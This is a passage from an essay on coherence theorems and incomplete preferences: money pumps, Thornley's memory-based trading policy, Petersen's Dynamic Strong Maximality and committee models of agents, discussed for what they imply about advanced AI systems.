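But the number of ordered pairs is a poor guide to how much an agent steers, compared with how far the agent narrows down the outcome when every option is available. The agent with gaps never ends up with A− or B−, so it rules out half of the options. The table adds two larger cases, each with 2,000 options that differ in kind and in grade. In both, the agent prefers higher grades to lower ones within a kind and has no preference between kinds.

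| Options | What is strictly ordered | Pairs ordered | Results still possible when everything is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A−, B, B− | nothing (a rock) | 0 of 6 | 4 |
| A, A−, B, B− | A over A−, B over B− | 2 of 6 | 2 |
| A, A−, B, B− | everything | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 2 kinds, 1,000 grades each | grades within a kind | 999,000 of 1,999,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 kinds, 2 grades each | grades within a kind | 1,000 of 1,999,000 | 1,000 |

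With two kinds and a thousand grades, the agent has no preference in just over half of all pairs, yet it rules out 1,998 of the 2,000 options, only one fewer than it would with a full ranking. So Thornley's description of an agent with gaps that is "as powerful and future-steering as you like" is at least consistent. With a thousand kinds and two grades, the agent rules out only half of the options, and Yudkowsky could fairly call it most of the way to a rock.

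Limiting the agent's options shows what it gives up. Suppose the two kinds are hospitals in two cities and the grade is the number of patients cured. If every result is possible, the agent cures a thousand people in one city or the other. But if it can cure only 3 patients in the first city or 900 in the second, it may well cure the 3. It has lost nothing by its own preferences, although almost anyone else would call this a waste. How much a gap weakens the agent's steering depends on which options fall on either side of it, so it can't be determined just by counting gaps.

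### A utility function for any behaviour

The rock shows how easily an agent with too few preferences avoids loss. Rohin Shah had earlier described the opposite problem, that every agent maximises some utility function if preferences can be about anything.

His construction looks at everything that has happened so far and at what the agent does next. It awards 1 point if the action is the one this agent would in fact take after that history, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets full marks at every step, and anything that behaved differently would get fewer. This works for a robot that does nothing but twitch, and for a rock, which gets full marks for lying still. (One commenter, who had co-written a paper with the same construction, pointed out that it needs a small repair. If a robot's habit is to walk off a cliff at the third step, it could swerve, forfeit one point and go on collecting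 points for years. The repair is to award nothing after the first departure from the habit.)

Twitching and lying still are not goal-directed, so Shah's conclusion about goal-directedness follows. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between goal-directedness and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

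A later commenter objected more strongly that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. The commenter argued that almost any training process that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, and so would eliminate a system that placed enormous value on circular histories for their own sake. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds the premise that outcomes are what matter to the agent, which the coherence argument had left out. That reply seems right to me insofar as the premise is a fact about how people train AI systems, which no theorem about preferences could establish.

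### A theorem about where things end up

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell answered the charge of triviality by fixing in advance what the utilities are about. They consider a process that moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together fully determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

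In this setting, some policies are optimal only if all the values are equal. Wentworth and Lorell open their proof with an example that is in effect a rock. Suppose a robot is in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a cellar. It can get from any room to any other in one step, but it always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall, and staying in the hall is optimal only if the hall is worth at least as much as the kitchen, so the two must have equal value. The same reasoning applies to the cellar, so all three rooms must have equal value.

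If the robot instead left the cellar for the hall but stayed put in the other two rooms, its policy would fit unequal values, such as 1 for the kitchen, 1 for the hall and 0 for the cellar.

The general proof works backwards from the end. A state one step before the end is worth as much as the best final state reachable from it, and earlier states are valued the same way, back to the start. Suppose that at some stage the agent picks X over Y from one state and Y over X from another, when both are reachable each time. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference, where a revealed preference is one inferred from choices. For the policy to be optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states the agent would reach from them. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have equal value. Otherwise, one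 can group the tied states, order the groups by the agent's choices, and number them in that order, which gives unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

If every final state has the same value, the utility function is the constant one in Thornley's reply. Wentworth and Lorell treat this case as trivial because every policy is then optimal. They do not dispute that the constant function fits the rock, but they show that no other function does once the outcomes are final states and we know what the agent would do from each starting point. This setup rules out Shah's scoring, which rewards actions along the way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if one could choose those rewards freely, any policy would be optimal for some non-trivial rewards.

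The theorem involves no trades and no one trying to exploit the agent, but it does not show that an agent with gaps loses anything, and it puts some such agents in the same class as the rock. Suppose the agent with two hospitals favours the first city from some starting points and the second city from others, whatever the numbers of patients. Every result in one city must then have the same value as every result in the other, so all 2,000 values are equal and only the constant function fits the agent. Yet the agent still steers a great deal, since it never cures fewer patients in a city when it could cure more there, and it rules out all but two results when all 2,000 are available.

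A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* raised the related objection that the theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and prove that a utility function exists, whereas this one starts from values on outcomes and identifies the policies that are best for them. Wentworth replied that he had a different question in mind. He said one can always model a system as maximising something, but what it maximises is usually short-term and concerns details close to the system itself. In his view, a system that exerts a lot of control over distant parts of the world, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, must be at least approximately a utility maximiser over those distant things.

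The agent with two hospitals makes this last claim doubtful, since it controls distant results very tightly within each city. Wentworth could answer that it does not control the choice between cities, which is where it fails to maximise, and that curing 3 patients instead of 900 does not suggest much power. This dispute rests on a disagreement about what a preference is. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence concerns revealed preferences, and that an agent has these even if we also credit it with preferences of some other kind. In their view, an agent that picks A over B in one place and B over A in another has contradicted itself, whereas Thornley thinks it may have no preference between the two.

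The theorem also depends on how finely the final states are divided. Another commenter imagined a house with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, A and B. If only the final room matters, a policy of going to room A from the front door and room B from the side door is inconsistent, unless the rooms are worth the same. But if the final state also records the route, and going straight ahead earns three extra points, then "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the policy is optimal. This point was accepted in the reply. Steve Byrnes described the extreme case, where the agent always starts from the same place and no two routes ever meet. Every route is then optimal for reaching its own final state, so the theorem rules out no policy.

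Byrnes thought this hardly matters in practice. With perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, one could translate a preference for never using one's little finger into an extremely long condition on the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. But in the real world, many different histories lead to the same outcome, as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger contains on that date can do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it.

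A more serious limit is that the theorem leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails completely if the agent cannot see which state it is in. The theorem also yields no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a powerful agent must be viewable as Bayesian, which was part of Yudkowsky's challenge.

### What to settle before the agent chooses

To test the coherence argument, a case must specify which outcomes the agent's preferences are about before anyone looks at what the agent does. The agent's choices can conflict only if these outcomes are coarse enough for different routes to lead to the same one. An example of such an outcome is what the agent holds when trading stops.

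The case must also specify the agent's strict preferences in advance. Otherwise, a defender who sees the agent swap A for A− can say that it never preferred A, and a critic who sees it swap A for B can say that it did prefer A. Thornley states his agent's preferences at the outset, including its strict preference for A over A−. The agent would pursue a dominated strategy if it ended up with A− when it could have kept A. Because a rock could never fail this way, the agent's success in avoiding dominated strategies would not be trivial.

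## A trader that remembers what it turned down

Thornley's own candidate is the agent with the options A, B and A−. A is the Fabergé egg, B is the wedding album, and A− is the same egg with a small scratch. The agent prefers the unscratched egg to the scratched one but cannot rank either against the album. Its preferences concern only what it holds when trading stops, and they stay the same throughout.

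### A pump that the agent can refuse

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent starts with the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and says that if the agent accepts, he will then offer to swap the album for the scratched egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the scratched egg, so it may accept both offers. If it does, it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one, even though it knew both offers in advance.

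The agent plays a smaller part in Yudkowsky's version. Yudkowsky reasoned that if someone has no preference between two goods, a dealer can swap them in either direction. Suppose the agent has the egg and $10, and has a preferential gap between the album and the egg plus any sum up to $10. A dealer following this reasoning gives the agent the album for the egg and $10, then takes the album back for the egg and $9. After ten rounds, the agent has the egg and no money.

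The traveller who goes round in circles by taxi is in a worse position than this agent. She strictly prefers each new city to the one she is in, so staying put would go against her preferences. Philosophers call a pump like hers forcing. The pump with the egg and the album is non-forcing, because the agent can refuse either swap without going against any preference. Yudkowsky's version fails because having no preference does not amount to giving consent.

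But being able to refuse doesn't fully protect the agent. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it would end up with the egg half the time, the album a quarter of the time, and the scratched egg a quarter of the time. That last one-in-four chance is enough to make it *liable* to pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley therefore needed a way for the agent to rule out the loss entirely while keeping its gap.

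### The policy and why it never backfires

He proposed a policy under which the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album has turned down the egg, so it refuses the scratched egg. The policy still lets the agent keep the egg at the start, or take the album and stop there.

The policy doesn't give the agent a new preference for the album over the scratched egg. Another agent with the same preferences and policy, but which started with the album, might well swap it for the scratched egg. It would lose nothing by doing so, since it never had the chance of a perfect egg.

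No utility function over final holdings fits the trades that both agents may make. One agent may swap the perfect egg for the album, and the other may swap the album for the scratched egg, so the scratched egg would need at least as much utility as the perfect one.

A policy that prevented losses by making the agent choose things it liked less would only replace one fault with another. Thornley proved that this never happens, given three assumptions:

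- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
- The agent is capable of backward induction, which means predicting what it would choose later and taking this into account now.

Suppose the agent can either stop with X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it strictly preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee this and stop. So if it goes on, at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X.

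Now suppose the policy makes the agent choose Z over Y, although it strictly prefers Y to Z. The policy must have ruled out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, and we have just seen that an agent that goes on is never in that position.

The same reasoning works for longer lists of options. If the policy allows one option, it also allows any other on the list that the agent strictly prefers, because anything the agent had turned down and strictly preferred to the new option would also be strictly preferred to the old one. We can therefore start with any allowed option and keep moving to strictly preferred ones until none remain. This process must end because there are finitely many options, so there is always an option that satisfies both the policy and the agent's preferences.

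In a comment on Thornley's argument, Michael St Jules pointed out that the policy needs a correction if uncertainty is resolved between choices. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favour of a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. It loses the toss, and someone then offers it a choice between $1 and nothing. Both are worse than $40, so the policy as stated forbids both, although the agent has made no mistake. The agent has to compare the $40 with its whole plan as it looked before the toss. The plan "toss the coin, and take the dollar if I lose" gave it an even chance of $100 or $1. It may reasonably have liked that at least as much as $40, so it can take the dollar.

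### Whether closed branches matter

Gustafsson also has a forcing pump against incomplete preferences, which would make the agent's freedom to refuse irrelevant. It rests on a principle called decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent will face, with a branch for each option. The principle says that what an agent may rationally do at any point in the tree depends only on what it can still reach from there, not on the branches it has already passed.

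If we accept this principle, the agent can't use its memory. When it holds the album and is offered the scratched egg, it must treat the offer the same way whether or not it once held a perfect egg. It would be free to accept if it had never held one, so it must also be free to accept after giving one up, and it could then end up with a scratched egg in place of a perfect one.

The principle has some appeal because it resembles the advice to ignore sunk costs. Someone who has paid to see a bad film should leave if she would enjoy the rest of the evening more elsewhere, whatever the ticket cost. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about final holdings also has no reason to consider closed branches (except perhaps to break ties), since the utility it assigns to the album or the scratched egg doesn't depend on how it got them.

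But the trader who refuses the scratched egg does not act against any preference, unlike the filmgoer who stays to get her money's worth when she would now prefer to leave. Gustafsson also has a different aim. He argues that rationality requires complete preferences, while people who use the coherence argument want to predict what advanced AI systems will do. Thornley thinks such a system could easily violate separability, because the policy makes it immune to these pumps without requiring it to give up anything it cares about.

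An agent without gaps could safely ignore the past, so a defender of separability could blame the losses on the gap. But an agent with a gap can avoid the losses by giving up either the gap or separability, and wanting to avoid them gives it no reason to choose one over the other. The coherence argument needs another reason to expect the agent to give up the gap.

Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, but he notes that they all assume complete preferences. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, those arguments don't show that it must satisfy the other axioms either.

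### What an onlooker would see

Two other commenters, Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq, objected that from the outside the policy is a set of complete preferences. An observer sees the agent end up with the egg or the album, and never with the scratched egg. A utility of 1 for the egg, 1 for the album and 0 for the scratched egg fits everything the agent might do. If we are worried about what AI systems do, it shouldn't matter that this one privately regards the album as incomparable with the egg.

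They are right about this one series of offers. Thornley answered that the gaps close only as the agent faces the relevant choices, and that some may never close.

How fast they close depends on the offers. Take the earlier case of two kinds of option with a thousand grades each. At the start, the agent may choose either option from any of the million pairs that contain one of each kind. Suppose it swaps a grade 900 of the first kind for a grade 900 of the second, and later swaps that for a grade 950 of the first. It has now turned down a grade 900 of each kind, so it will never again accept anything below 900 as long as it can keep what it holds. It may still choose either option only when both are grade 900 or above, which leaves 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, or about 1 per cent of the original million.

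So two swaps make 99 per cent of the gaps irrelevant to what the agent does, which supports Steiner and Bushnaq. But the remaining pairs contain the best options, the ones a powerful agent is most likely to be choosing between. In those pairs the agent still fails the sweetening test. It might take a grade 950 of the first kind over a grade 960 of the second, and might equally have done so if the second had been a 961. An onlooker also couldn't have known before the trading began where the agent's limits would fall.

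Much of this disagreement comes from asking about different sets of behaviour. Some complete ranking will usually fit what the agent has done so far, but none fits everything it would have done from every starting point, as the two agents with the egg and the album show. A prediction about machines that don't exist yet has to cover every starting point, because nobody knows where those machines will start.

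### Surprise offers and the cost of a memory

The proof assumes that agents know in advance what trades they will be offered, but they rarely do. Thornley at first set aside cases where they don't, arguing that if an agent loses out because it couldn't foresee later trades, this shows a lack of knowledge rather than a defect in its preferences. He later softened this position.

An agent that can always decline a trade doesn't need foresight to follow this policy. Suppose that what it holds is no worse than anything it has turned down, and it gets an unexpected offer. If it strictly prefers the new thing, the policy allows the swap, because anything it had turned down and preferred to the new thing would also be better than what it holds, which contradicts the supposition. If it doesn't strictly prefer the new thing, it can keep what it has. Either way, it still holds something no worse than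 anything it has turned down.

The policy runs into trouble when refusing is impossible. If a thief takes the album and the only thing for sale is a scratched egg, an agent that once turned down a perfect egg would have to go without, even if it would much rather have a scratched egg than nothing. As with the lost coin toss, the agent has to judge its plan as it looked beforehand. (An agent that knows the odds of various offers, but not which one will come, has the further option of choosing its whole plan in advance.)

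An agent with gaps has to keep a record of what it has turned down, unlike an expected-utility maximiser, which can compare the utility of a new offer with that of its present holding. The record needs only one entry for each kind of option, the best one the agent has turned down, however many grades there are. But a thousand kinds would still require a thousand entries. If several copies of the agent trade on its behalf, they all need access to the same record. Otherwise one copy could swap the egg for the album and another could swap the album for the scratched egg.

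An agent with very many gaps in its preferences might therefore find it easier to rank every option and forget the past. That would give it a reason to complete its preferences, but the strength of that reason depends on how difficult storage and communication are, and for a computer they are easy.

### Petersen's choice rule

Thornley argued for this policy briefly in a blog post, and Wentworth and Lorell were not convinced. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they agreed that no utility function can represent preferences of this kind, but argued that agents with them play strictly dominated strategies.

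Sami Petersen tried to prove them wrong in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it, and invulnerable if it is both. An invulnerable agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

His rule builds on one from the philosopher Richard Bradley. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that rationality requires neither complete nor transitive preferences, only Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. As Petersen explains it, an agent is Suzumura consistent if it never has a circle of options in which it likes each at least as much as the next and at least one strictly more than the next.

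Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, tells such an agent to discard every option that it likes strictly less than some other option, and then also to discard any option that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. Suppose it prefers an egg to a vase, is indifferent between the vase and a clock, and has a gap between the egg and the clock. It discards the vase because the egg is better, and then the clock because it is no better than the vase. (If its preferences were transitive, it would already prefer the egg to the clock.)

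Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. An agent may follow a plan if it passes Bradley's test now and no other plan that passes was strictly better at an earlier point. In the egg and album pump, keeping the album and taking the scratched egg both pass Bradley's test at the second offer, because the agent can't rank them. But before the first offer, a plan that ended with the scratched egg was strictly worse than one that kept the perfect egg, so the agent may not take the scratched egg now. The earlier comparison only chooses between plans that already pass Bradley's test, so it never makes the agent act against a present preference.

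Petersen first shows that an agent needs no foresight to escape forcing pumps when there are no chance events. If it is Suzumura consistent and uses Bradley's rule one step at a time, no series of trades can force it to lose. It might still lose by accident, as the coin-tossing trader does.

To rule out accidents, the agent has to plan ahead. Petersen considers an agent that looks over the decision tree at every step, picks a plan that is acceptable by his rule and starts on it, but can change its plan at any later step. He proves that any plan the agent finds acceptable now will remain acceptable later, and that any continuation it finds acceptable later was acceptable from the start. So it never ends up with a result worse than another it could have had. The proof extends to trees with chance events, so long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after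 it.

An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need even that restriction. It stays consistent over time even when it faces someone who predicts its later choices and acts on the prediction. With Bradley's original rule, the agent can still miss a sure gain, because the rule compares options only at one point in the tree. Petersen's rule prevents this. An agent that commits to its best plan at the outset and never reconsiders is invulnerable almost by definition.

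Petersen's results answer the claim that gaps inevitably lead to dominated strategies. They also answer Wentworth, who had told Thornley he suspected that the counterexamples worked only because their decision trees were small and implicitly excluded most possible trades. Petersen replied that his results hold for trees of any size and complexity. The results do assume that the agent has stable preferences and only finitely many plans. Petersen's website lists the paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

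### When the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete

Steiner and Bushnaq's objection, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, also applies to his agent. After enough choices, the agent might behave just like one with complete preferences, and the gaps in its preferences would then make no practical difference.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows the whole tree, or at least has beliefs about every way it might turn out. In a section written with Eric Chen, he imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict that it will get there. But it could have gone to the hay instead, and heading for the water doesn't mean that it prefers water.

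Wentworth objected that, on his reading, the agent somehow picks a plan at the beginning and then acts as though it had complete preferences matching that plan. If so, Petersen had only made the gaps close at the start instead of later. Petersen replied that an agent that picks the album today, when it could have had an egg and a dollar, may pick the egg and the dollar tomorrow. Assuming that it strictly prefers the album would give the wrong prediction.

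He gave another commenter a longer example, restated here with eggs and albums. An agent chooses between an egg alone and an album plus a dollar, then between an album alone and an egg plus a dollar. It keeps what it chooses both times. Under Petersen's rule, it may leave with two eggs and a dollar, two albums and a dollar, or one of each and two dollars. It may not leave with one of each and no dollars, because it could have had the same things and two dollars more.

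Suppose the values of these things add up. Two eggs and a dollar are then the best choice only if an egg is worth at least a dollar more than an album, and two albums and a dollar are the best choice only if an album is worth at least a dollar more than an egg. No single set of values makes both choices best, though the agent may end up with either. The commenter accepted that incomplete preferences give better predictions here, but asked what use they are to someone who wants to *build* an agent, since an agent with complete preferences could have produced whatever this one ends up doing. That is true of any one result, but an agent with complete preferences couldn't have been equally willing to produce the other. Whether this matters depends on what the builder wants the agent to be neutral about.

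A third commenter found a case where foresight does determine the agent's choice despite a preferential gap. The agent has no preference between an egg and an album, but it knows that if it takes the album, it can later swap it for an egg and a dollar. Petersen's rule forbids it to take the plain egg, since it could get the same egg and a dollar by taking the album first. So it reliably chooses the album. Petersen answered that it may still end up with either the album or the egg and the dollar. Both points are correct, because the rule forces the agent's first choice but not its final result. An onlooker who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers albums.

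Gaps can close in a stronger sense if the agent meets a possibility it had never thought of. Suppose it believes it is only choosing between the egg and the album, and takes the album. Then someone unexpectedly offers it a scratched egg. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids the agent to choose anything worse than an option it knew it had earlier, so it has to keep the album. It now reliably picks one of two things it can't compare, without ever having chosen a plan that took account of the scratched egg.

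Petersen proves limits on how far this can go, leaving out chance events. If the surprise adds new choices but no new results, no gaps close. If it adds new results, the agent may still choose freely between available options that it can't compare with one another, as long as no result is strictly better than any of them. He also divides the possible results into classes, where two results share a class exactly when the agent can compare them. The agent remains free to choose between at least as many results as there are classes. The perfect egg and the album are an example, since each is the best result in its class.

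With two kinds of option and a thousand grades of each, the proof guarantees a free choice between only two of the 2,000 results. Petersen warns that his argument about known trees is conceptual and has no formal proof.

The division into classes also requires that if A can be compared with B, and B with C, then A can be compared with C. Most everyday preference gaps don't meet this condition. Someone who would trade an apple for a banana plus $10,000 can compare that bundle with the apple and with the banana alone, but she can't compare the apple with the banana. Her options therefore don't divide into separate classes, and the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

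## An agent that does not know which offer will come

The trader with the egg and the album avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down. Memory doesn't help an agent that will get only one offer, because it hasn't turned anything down when the offer comes. We can also use such an agent to build what Yudkowsky asked for in March 2023: a set of preferences, a couple of different inputs, and what the agent does after each.

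Suppose one of two dealers will call on the agent today, and the agent doesn't know which. Both are giving away the same wedding album. The careless dealer also has a scratched Fabergé egg, and the careful dealer has a perfect one. Whoever comes will let the agent pick one thing, and neither will ever come back. As before, the agent prefers the perfect egg to the scratched one and has a preferential gap between the album and either egg. If the careless dealer comes, it takes the scratched egg. If the careful dealer comes, it takes the album. (In Thornley's letters, it takes A− when it can have A− or B, and B when it can have A or B.)

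No utility function fits both choices, because the scratched egg would again need at least as much utility as the perfect one. But neither choice on its own violates any of the agent's preferences.

### Four plans

The agent could follow any of four simple plans: always take the egg, always take the album, take the egg only if it is perfect, or take the egg only if it is scratched. It follows the last.

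If the two dealers are equally likely to come, "egg only if scratched" gives the agent an even chance of the scratched egg or the album, and "egg only if perfect" gives it an even chance of the perfect egg or the album. The plans differ only in which egg the agent might get. So an agent that satisfies the independence axiom strictly prefers "egg only if perfect" before either dealer comes, and by its own standards its actual plan is dominated.

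The result doesn't depend on even odds. Suppose the careless dealer comes three days in four. If the agent simply switched plans, its chance of getting the album would rise from 1/4 to 3/4, and it can't say whether that is good or bad. It can instead keep the chance at 1/4 by always taking the perfect egg from the careful dealer and randomising with the careless dealer, so that it takes the album one time in three (3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4). The chance of the scratched egg then falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and the agent gains a 1/4 chance of the perfect egg.

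In general, let *q* be the chance that the careless dealer comes. Suppose the agent takes the album from him with probability *x* and the perfect egg from the careful dealer with probability *y*. The agent is as likely as before to end up with the album if *qx* = (1 − *q*)*y*. Some positive *x* and *y* satisfy this whenever both dealers have a chance of coming. The agent then swaps some of its chance of a scratched egg for an equal chance of a perfect one.

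### Before and after the knock

An agent that chooses only after seeing the offer can defend its choices. If the careless dealer comes, the agent takes the scratched egg. The other plan would have given it the album, which it doesn't prefer to the scratched egg. If the careful dealer comes, the agent ends up with the album when it could have had a perfect egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. In both cases, the agent had no option that it preferred to the one it took.

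Philosophers call choices with this structure Opaque Sweetening cases, and two principles conflict in them. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of final outcomes that the agent prefers, which counts against "egg only if scratched". Statewise Maximality allows that choice, because under it an agent needn't rank a gamble lower if it is guaranteed not to turn out worse by the agent's preferences. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with Stochastic Dominance and try to rebut two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality.

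An agent that accepts Statewise Maximality can keep "egg only if scratched", but it must give up independence, at least for gambles of this kind. It prefers the perfect egg to the scratched one, but does not prefer an even chance of the perfect egg or the album to an even chance of the scratched egg or the album. This defence therefore gives up more than Thornley's, whose agent had to violate only completeness.

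An agent with any foresight also hardly needs this defence. "Egg only if perfect" never requires the agent to take something it likes less, because it can't rank the album against either egg. It can choose this plan in the morning and carry it out in the afternoon without changing its preferences. The rule for plans in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also leads to this plan, since it forbids any plan that was strictly worse than another acceptable one at an earlier point. An agent that first considers the matter when the dealer arrives has no such earlier point, but its designer may have had one and could have given it a better habit.

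### Committees and markets

A committee whose members each have a veto can easily end up taking an egg only if it is scratched, perverse as that sounds. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, used such committees to explain how a system can be safe from exploitation without a utility function. In his example, the committee prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushrooms alone, or the reverse.

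A two-member committee behaves exactly like this if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can block any change. The committee has no hidden preference between the two toppings. A dealer can't lead it through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, because every trade has to leave both members at least as well off.

Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles fit some committee of this kind. Each member scores the options on a scale, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when it is higher on every scale. The smallest number of scales that works is called the order dimension. Two scales are enough for the pizzas, and a finite number is enough for any finite set of options.

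His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders accept a deal only if it leaves none of them worse off, and a market is about as hard to exploit as anything we know. But how the market responds to an offer depends on which traders are rich, and this depends on earlier trades. The same prices can therefore go with different holdings, according to the route by which the market reached them. The traders will never spontaneously hand wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between two distributions of wealth and simply stays with the one it has. Wentworth concluded that a market has no utility function in general. (A commenter on a later post, who had searched the economics literature with a colleague, found no general proof of this.)

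Now suppose a committee meets the two dealers. The careless dealer gives the committee the scratched egg and offers to exchange it for the album. The careful dealer gives the committee the album and offers to exchange it for the perfect egg. If one member prefers either egg to the album and the other prefers the album to either egg, the first blocks the careless dealer's exchange and the second blocks the careful dealer's. The committee keeps what it was given, so it ends up with an egg only when the egg is scratched.

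Wentworth's essay left out uncertainty. He conjectured that, with uncertainty included, a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers could represent any unexploitable system of this kind, and he called that a wide-open problem. Uncertainty matters in the dealer example because the committee's policy of refusing both exchanges is a mistake, even though neither refusal is a mistake on its own.

### Scoring the plans

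Suppose the committee is a married couple. The husband gives the perfect egg a utility of 2, the scratched egg 1 and the album 0. The wife gives the album 2, the perfect egg 1 and the scratched egg 0. Both prefer the perfect egg to the scratched one but disagree about the album, so together they have the agent's preferences. The table gives the expected utility of each plan when the dealers are equally likely.

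| Plan | Husband | Wife | Best if the husband's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the egg | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 or more |
| Egg only if perfect | 1 | 1.5 | from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Always the album | 0 | 2 | 1/3 or less |
| Egg only if scratched | 0.5 | 1 | never |

"Egg only if perfect" gives each of them half a point more than "egg only if scratched".

The last column comes from adding the couple's utilities with a weight *w* for the husband and 1 − *w* for the wife. The scratched egg then scores *w*, the album 2(1 − *w*) and the perfect egg 1 + *w*. Taking the scratched egg over the album is best only if *w* is at least 2/3. But taking the album over the perfect egg is best only if *w* is at most 1/3, so no weight makes both choices best.

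Demski's reading of the complete class theorem, with people in place of states, implies that this match between domination and weights is general. If a committee can mix its plans by tossing coins, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. That sum is the expected utility of a single function, the members' utilities added with the same weights. So if the couple know the odds and choose an undominated plan, an onlooker can always describe that plan as the choice of a single expected-utility maximiser.

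This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to meet Yudkowsky's challenge with two inputs and known odds. If no utility function fits the agent's behaviour, both members would vote to change it.

But the couple only have to rule out one of the four plans to avoid the loss, and they can do that without becoming expected-utility maximisers. Their preferences don't settle which of the other three plans they should choose, so someone who knows all their preferences still can't predict whether they will take the egg from the careless dealer.

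### Where the committee comes from

The couple's utilities were invented for the example, but any agent with gaps must have something like them if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that without completeness, the remaining axioms yield a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. The agent is like a committee that ranks lotteries only when its members are unanimous, although the committee may need infinitely many members.

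The theorem supplies part of what Wentworth was looking for, but it doesn't prove his conjecture. It takes the probabilities as given and starts from axioms about preferences, whereas he wanted to start from the fact that nobody can exploit the system.

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) goes further and drops completeness, transitivity and continuity, keeping only independence and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The agent's preferences are then represented by a set of coalitions, each made up of utility functions. The agent likes one lottery at least as much as another when every coalition contains at least one function that gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility. The functions can be thought of as the agent's rational "selves", with a preference holding when no coalition of selves unanimously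 rejects it.

If we restore continuity and transitivity, each coalition can be reduced to a single member, and the result is the unanimous committee again. If we instead restore continuity and completeness, every two coalitions must share a member. Majority voting among three people is an example. The coalitions are the three possible pairs, any two pairs share a person, and an option loses only if both members of some pair prefer the other option. Such a vote always gives an answer, but the answers can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

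The husband and wife can also form one coalition of two. An option is then at least as good as another if at least one of them thinks so. The album is now exactly as good as either egg, even though the perfect egg is better than the scratched one. These preferences are complete, but they violate transitivity because indifference doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The strict preferences between the three things are the same as before. Which axiom the agent violates therefore depends partly on whether we describe its lack of a strict preference as incomparability or as indifference.

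### A contract between the members

Wentworth changed his mind about committees after Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that their members would make deals. (*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells an argument on the subject that began in a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky.) Wentworth and Lorell wrote up the objection in *Why Not Subagents?*, prompted by Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences in AI safety. They claim that a system with preferential gaps can sign a contract with itself, or modify itself, to better satisfy its original preferences, and that doing so leaves it with complete preferences.

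In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Both give plain cheese 0 and sausage 4. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of these.

A small version with two offers and no sausage shows the effect a contract can have. They start with plain cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. They accept the first offer, whatever it is. After that, their vetoes block every swap except mushroom for pepperoni. They finish with mushroom 2 times in 9, anchovy 3 times in 9 and pepperoni 4 times in 9.

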